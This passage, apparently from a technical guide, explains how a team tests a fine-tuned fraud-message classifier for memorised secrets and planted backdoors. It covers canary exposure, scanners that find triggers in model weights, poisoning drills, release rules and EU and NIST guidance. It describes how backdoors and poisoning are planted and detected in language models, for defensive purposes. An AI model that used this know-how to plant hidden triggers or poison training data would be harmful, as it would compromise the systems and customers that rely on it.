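Disclosure tests also rely on planted data. The team adds an invented secret to the training data, trains the model and measures how much easier the secret has become to guess. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, call these secrets canaries and describe the method in four steps:

1. Choose a format, such as "my reference is" followed by four digits, and pick the digits at random.
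2. Insert the string into the training data, using different strings for different numbers of repetitions.
3. Train a test model with exactly the same settings as the real one.
4. Score every possible string with the model and find the planted string's position in the ranking.

The result is the string's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure}(s) = \log_2|R| - \log_2 \text{rank}(s)$$

Here $R$ is the set of possible strings, and the string to which the model assigns the highest probability has rank 1. There are 10,000 four-digit strings, so the maximum exposure is 13.29. A planted string at rank 40 has an exposure of 7.97. An attacker who guesses in order of rank reaches it in 40 tries, while random guessing takes about 5,000 on average. A string that the model has never trained on has a median exposure of 1.

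Carlini and colleagues showed that a model can memorise training data even when its validation score is good. They added one sentence containing an invented social security number to a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and stopped when the validation loss was lowest. Given the first few digits, the model completed the number. Only differential privacy solved the problem, with some loss of quality; stopping earlier and other common ways of preventing overfitting did not.

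Memorisation also depends on how much other data the model is trained on. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, four copies of a planted pair were enough for the model to memorise it completely. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests the ends of sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences, and a string inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10. The payments app's dataset of 5,000 messages is much closer in size to the translation model's.

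For a classifier that outputs only labels, the team can instead rank the 10,000 strings by the probability the classifier gives the planted message's label on each one, as in the reconstruction attacks described earlier. *Privacy Leakage in Text Classification* reports a success rate of 0.1 for recovering the last token of a string planted 100 times. The rate rose to between 0.4 and 0.5 when the researchers also planted 25 to 99 copies of a supporting string, compared with about 0.003 to 0.012 for random guessing. This is a severe test, because a customer's phone number would normally appear far fewer than 100 times.

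Schwarzschild and colleagues found that exposure also depends heavily on how the team plants the strings. They added 64 invented customers to Banking77, each with a name and a four-digit reference, and trained GPT-OSS-20B to write the label, the name and the reference. In one version the customer's message showed the reference, and in another they redacted it from the message but left it in the answer. They always hid the reference during testing.

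| Training condition | Times each string appeared | Median exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Reference visible in the message | 64 | Below 1.2 |
| Reference redacted from the message | 16 | 13.29 |
| Redacted, all strings equally frequent | 4 | 3.36 |
| Redacted, other strings more frequent | 4 | 13.29 |
| Redacted, early in training | 8 | 3.68 |
| Redacted, late in training | 8 | 13.29 |

When the reference was visible in the message, the model could lower its loss by learning to copy it, without memorising anything. In the test, when the reference was replaced with a new one, the model wrote the new one every time. When the reference was missing from the message, the model could lower its loss only by memorising which customer had which number.

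If a student is trained to write out its reasoning, incomplete redaction could make it memorise more than no redaction at all. Suppose a tool removes Priya Shah's phone number from her message but leaves it in the teacher's explanation. The training data then matches the redacted version of the experiment. A team that trains on explanations should include this case in its disclosure test. The problem doesn't arise if the student learns only labels.

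The last two rows of the table come from training with a constant learning rate. When the learning rate fell during training, early strings had a median exposure of 8.76 and late ones 1.32, the reverse of the earlier pattern. A team that puts all its strings in one part of the training data could therefore get a misleadingly low result. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced, and varying the position and number of strings. They also warn that low exposure does not guarantee privacy, because invented codes may behave differently from real personal details and an attacker may use other prompts.

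### Scanning a finished model for triggers

A team that downloads a base model cannot inspect the data it was trained on, so several researchers have tried to find backdoors from the model alone. One approach is to look for unusual changes in the weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a scanner that flags any fine-tuned model that scores higher than every model in a clean group. The scanner detected every backdoored model in the study.

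The scanner also raised false alarms when the training settings changed. It flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. After the researchers adjusted for the overall size of the weight changes, it flagged none of the six and still detected all 50 backdoored models in that test. Zero false alarms in six models is weak evidence, since it is compatible with a true rate of up to 39%. The payments app would also need clean models for comparison, and models trained on its own log might all contain the same backdoor.

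Other scanners try to extract the trigger from the model. One from 2026, Trigger-in-the-Haystack, has a generative model write text without a prompt, in the hope that it will repeat poisoned training examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that idea on a model with a planted backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers. This approach would not work on a BERT-style classifier, which does not generate text.

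*Patronus* (2025), which searches for triggers in pretrained language models, illustrates another kind of false alarm. More rounds of searching found more real triggers, but the search could also return words that no attacker had planted. Such a word might still change the classifier's answers, so the team should add it to fraud reports from the gold set and check whether the classifier labels them differently. If it does, the word is a problem even if no attacker planted it.

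Scanning is therefore most useful for deciding when to investigate a model. If a scanner falsely flags 5% of clean models, a company that retrains every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. That is manageable if somebody has time to follow up each alarm. A clean scan is not enough reason to trust a base model from an unknown publisher.

### Release rules

The team should decide what counts as a pass before it sees the results. It does not need to repeat every test each time it retrains.

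| Test | When to run it | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Gold set, scored by class | Every retraining | Recall or false alarms outside the limit for either class |
| Search for test messages in the training file | Every retraining | Any match that the team has not removed |
| Candidate triggers added to fraud reports | Every retraining | A name or phrase that changes labels without a good reason |
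| Injected text against the teacher | New teacher, new model version or new prompt | Any wording that works repeatedly |
| Planted strings | New base model, training settings or redaction tool | Exposure clearly above that of strings left out of training |
| Poisoning drill | New entry route or filter, and once a year | An attack that succeeds at a cost outsiders could afford |

A new version that passes should first run in parallel with the old one. Both label every live message, but the app acts only on the old version's labels. With two possible labels, one version must be right whenever they disagree, so staff only have to read the disagreements to find out which version is more accurate. If the new version is right in $b$ of these cases and the old one in $c$, the difference is unlikely to be chance when the following value is above about 2 or below about −2:

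$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

Suppose the two versions disagree on 400 of a month's 20,000 messages, and the new one is right about 230 of them. Then $z$ is 3, so the new version is more accurate overall. But suppose 60 of the 400 messages are fraud reports, and the new version is right about only 20 of those, compared with 40 for the old one. The new version would miss 20 more fraud reports a month, even though its accuracy is 0.3 points higher. A separate limit for each class would stop that release.

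Parallel running may also expose an attack on a group of messages. If the new version has learned to put reports about the fake shop in "other" and the old one has not, all 12 of the month's reports will be among the 400 disagreements. A person reading the disagreements has a good chance of noticing the repeated name. This method fails if the attack has already affected the old version, so staff should also check a random sample of the agreements, as they would with two labellers.

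The gold set should stay the same from one retraining to the next, because otherwise a change in the score could come from the test rather than the classifier. Using the gold set to choose between versions makes the best one look better than it is. If the team trains 12 equally good versions, each with a true recall of 90%, and tests each on 400 fraud reports, the scores will have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the highest will on average be 2.4 points too high. The team should choose between versions with a validation set and use the gold set only for the final candidate. It also needs a new set of recent messages each month, since a fixed set cannot contain new scams.

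Teams should control access to the gold set as carefully as access to the training data. A person who can edit both can plant a backdoor in the training data and then remove the gold-set messages that would reveal it. Different people should control the two datasets, and the release record should include a fingerprint of each file.

To return to an earlier version, the team needs that version's weights, settings and input-preparation code. The team should practise switching back before it has to. If it rents the model, it also has to track shutdown dates. For example, OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, babbage-002 and davinci-002 (the base model for the Jatmo students).

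Going back one version may not undo a poisoning attack, because the planted messages may have entered the training data months earlier. The team can use the origin records to find the last version trained without those messages. If that version is too old to use, the team can switch back to the prompted classifier while it trains a new version on clean data, so it should keep the prompt and keep testing it.

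### Guidance and law

NIST AI 100-2 defines a vocabulary of attacks and describes defences, but following it is voluntary. For targeted poisoning, it covers access controls, data validation, and records of where the data came from and whether anyone has changed it. For backdoors, it discusses cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the finished model, and the limits of each.

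The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit organisation, gives more direct instructions in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entry on data and model poisoning recommends tracking the origin of data, checking suppliers, versioning datasets, restricting the sources a model can reach, watching the training loss for anomalies and testing the model with simulated attacks. It does not specify how many planted examples a system should withstand, so a company would have to set that number itself, for example from the results of a drill.

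Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act sets binding requirements for high-risk systems only. These systems must be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of the training data or of pretrained components. If a system continues to learn after release, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This would apply to a high-risk classifier that retrains on its own answers.

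These duties fall on the provider, meaning the organisation that develops a high-risk system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes classifying emergency calls and filtering job applications. Its entry on credit scoring excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, so the payments app's classifier would probably not count as high-risk. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for those uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.
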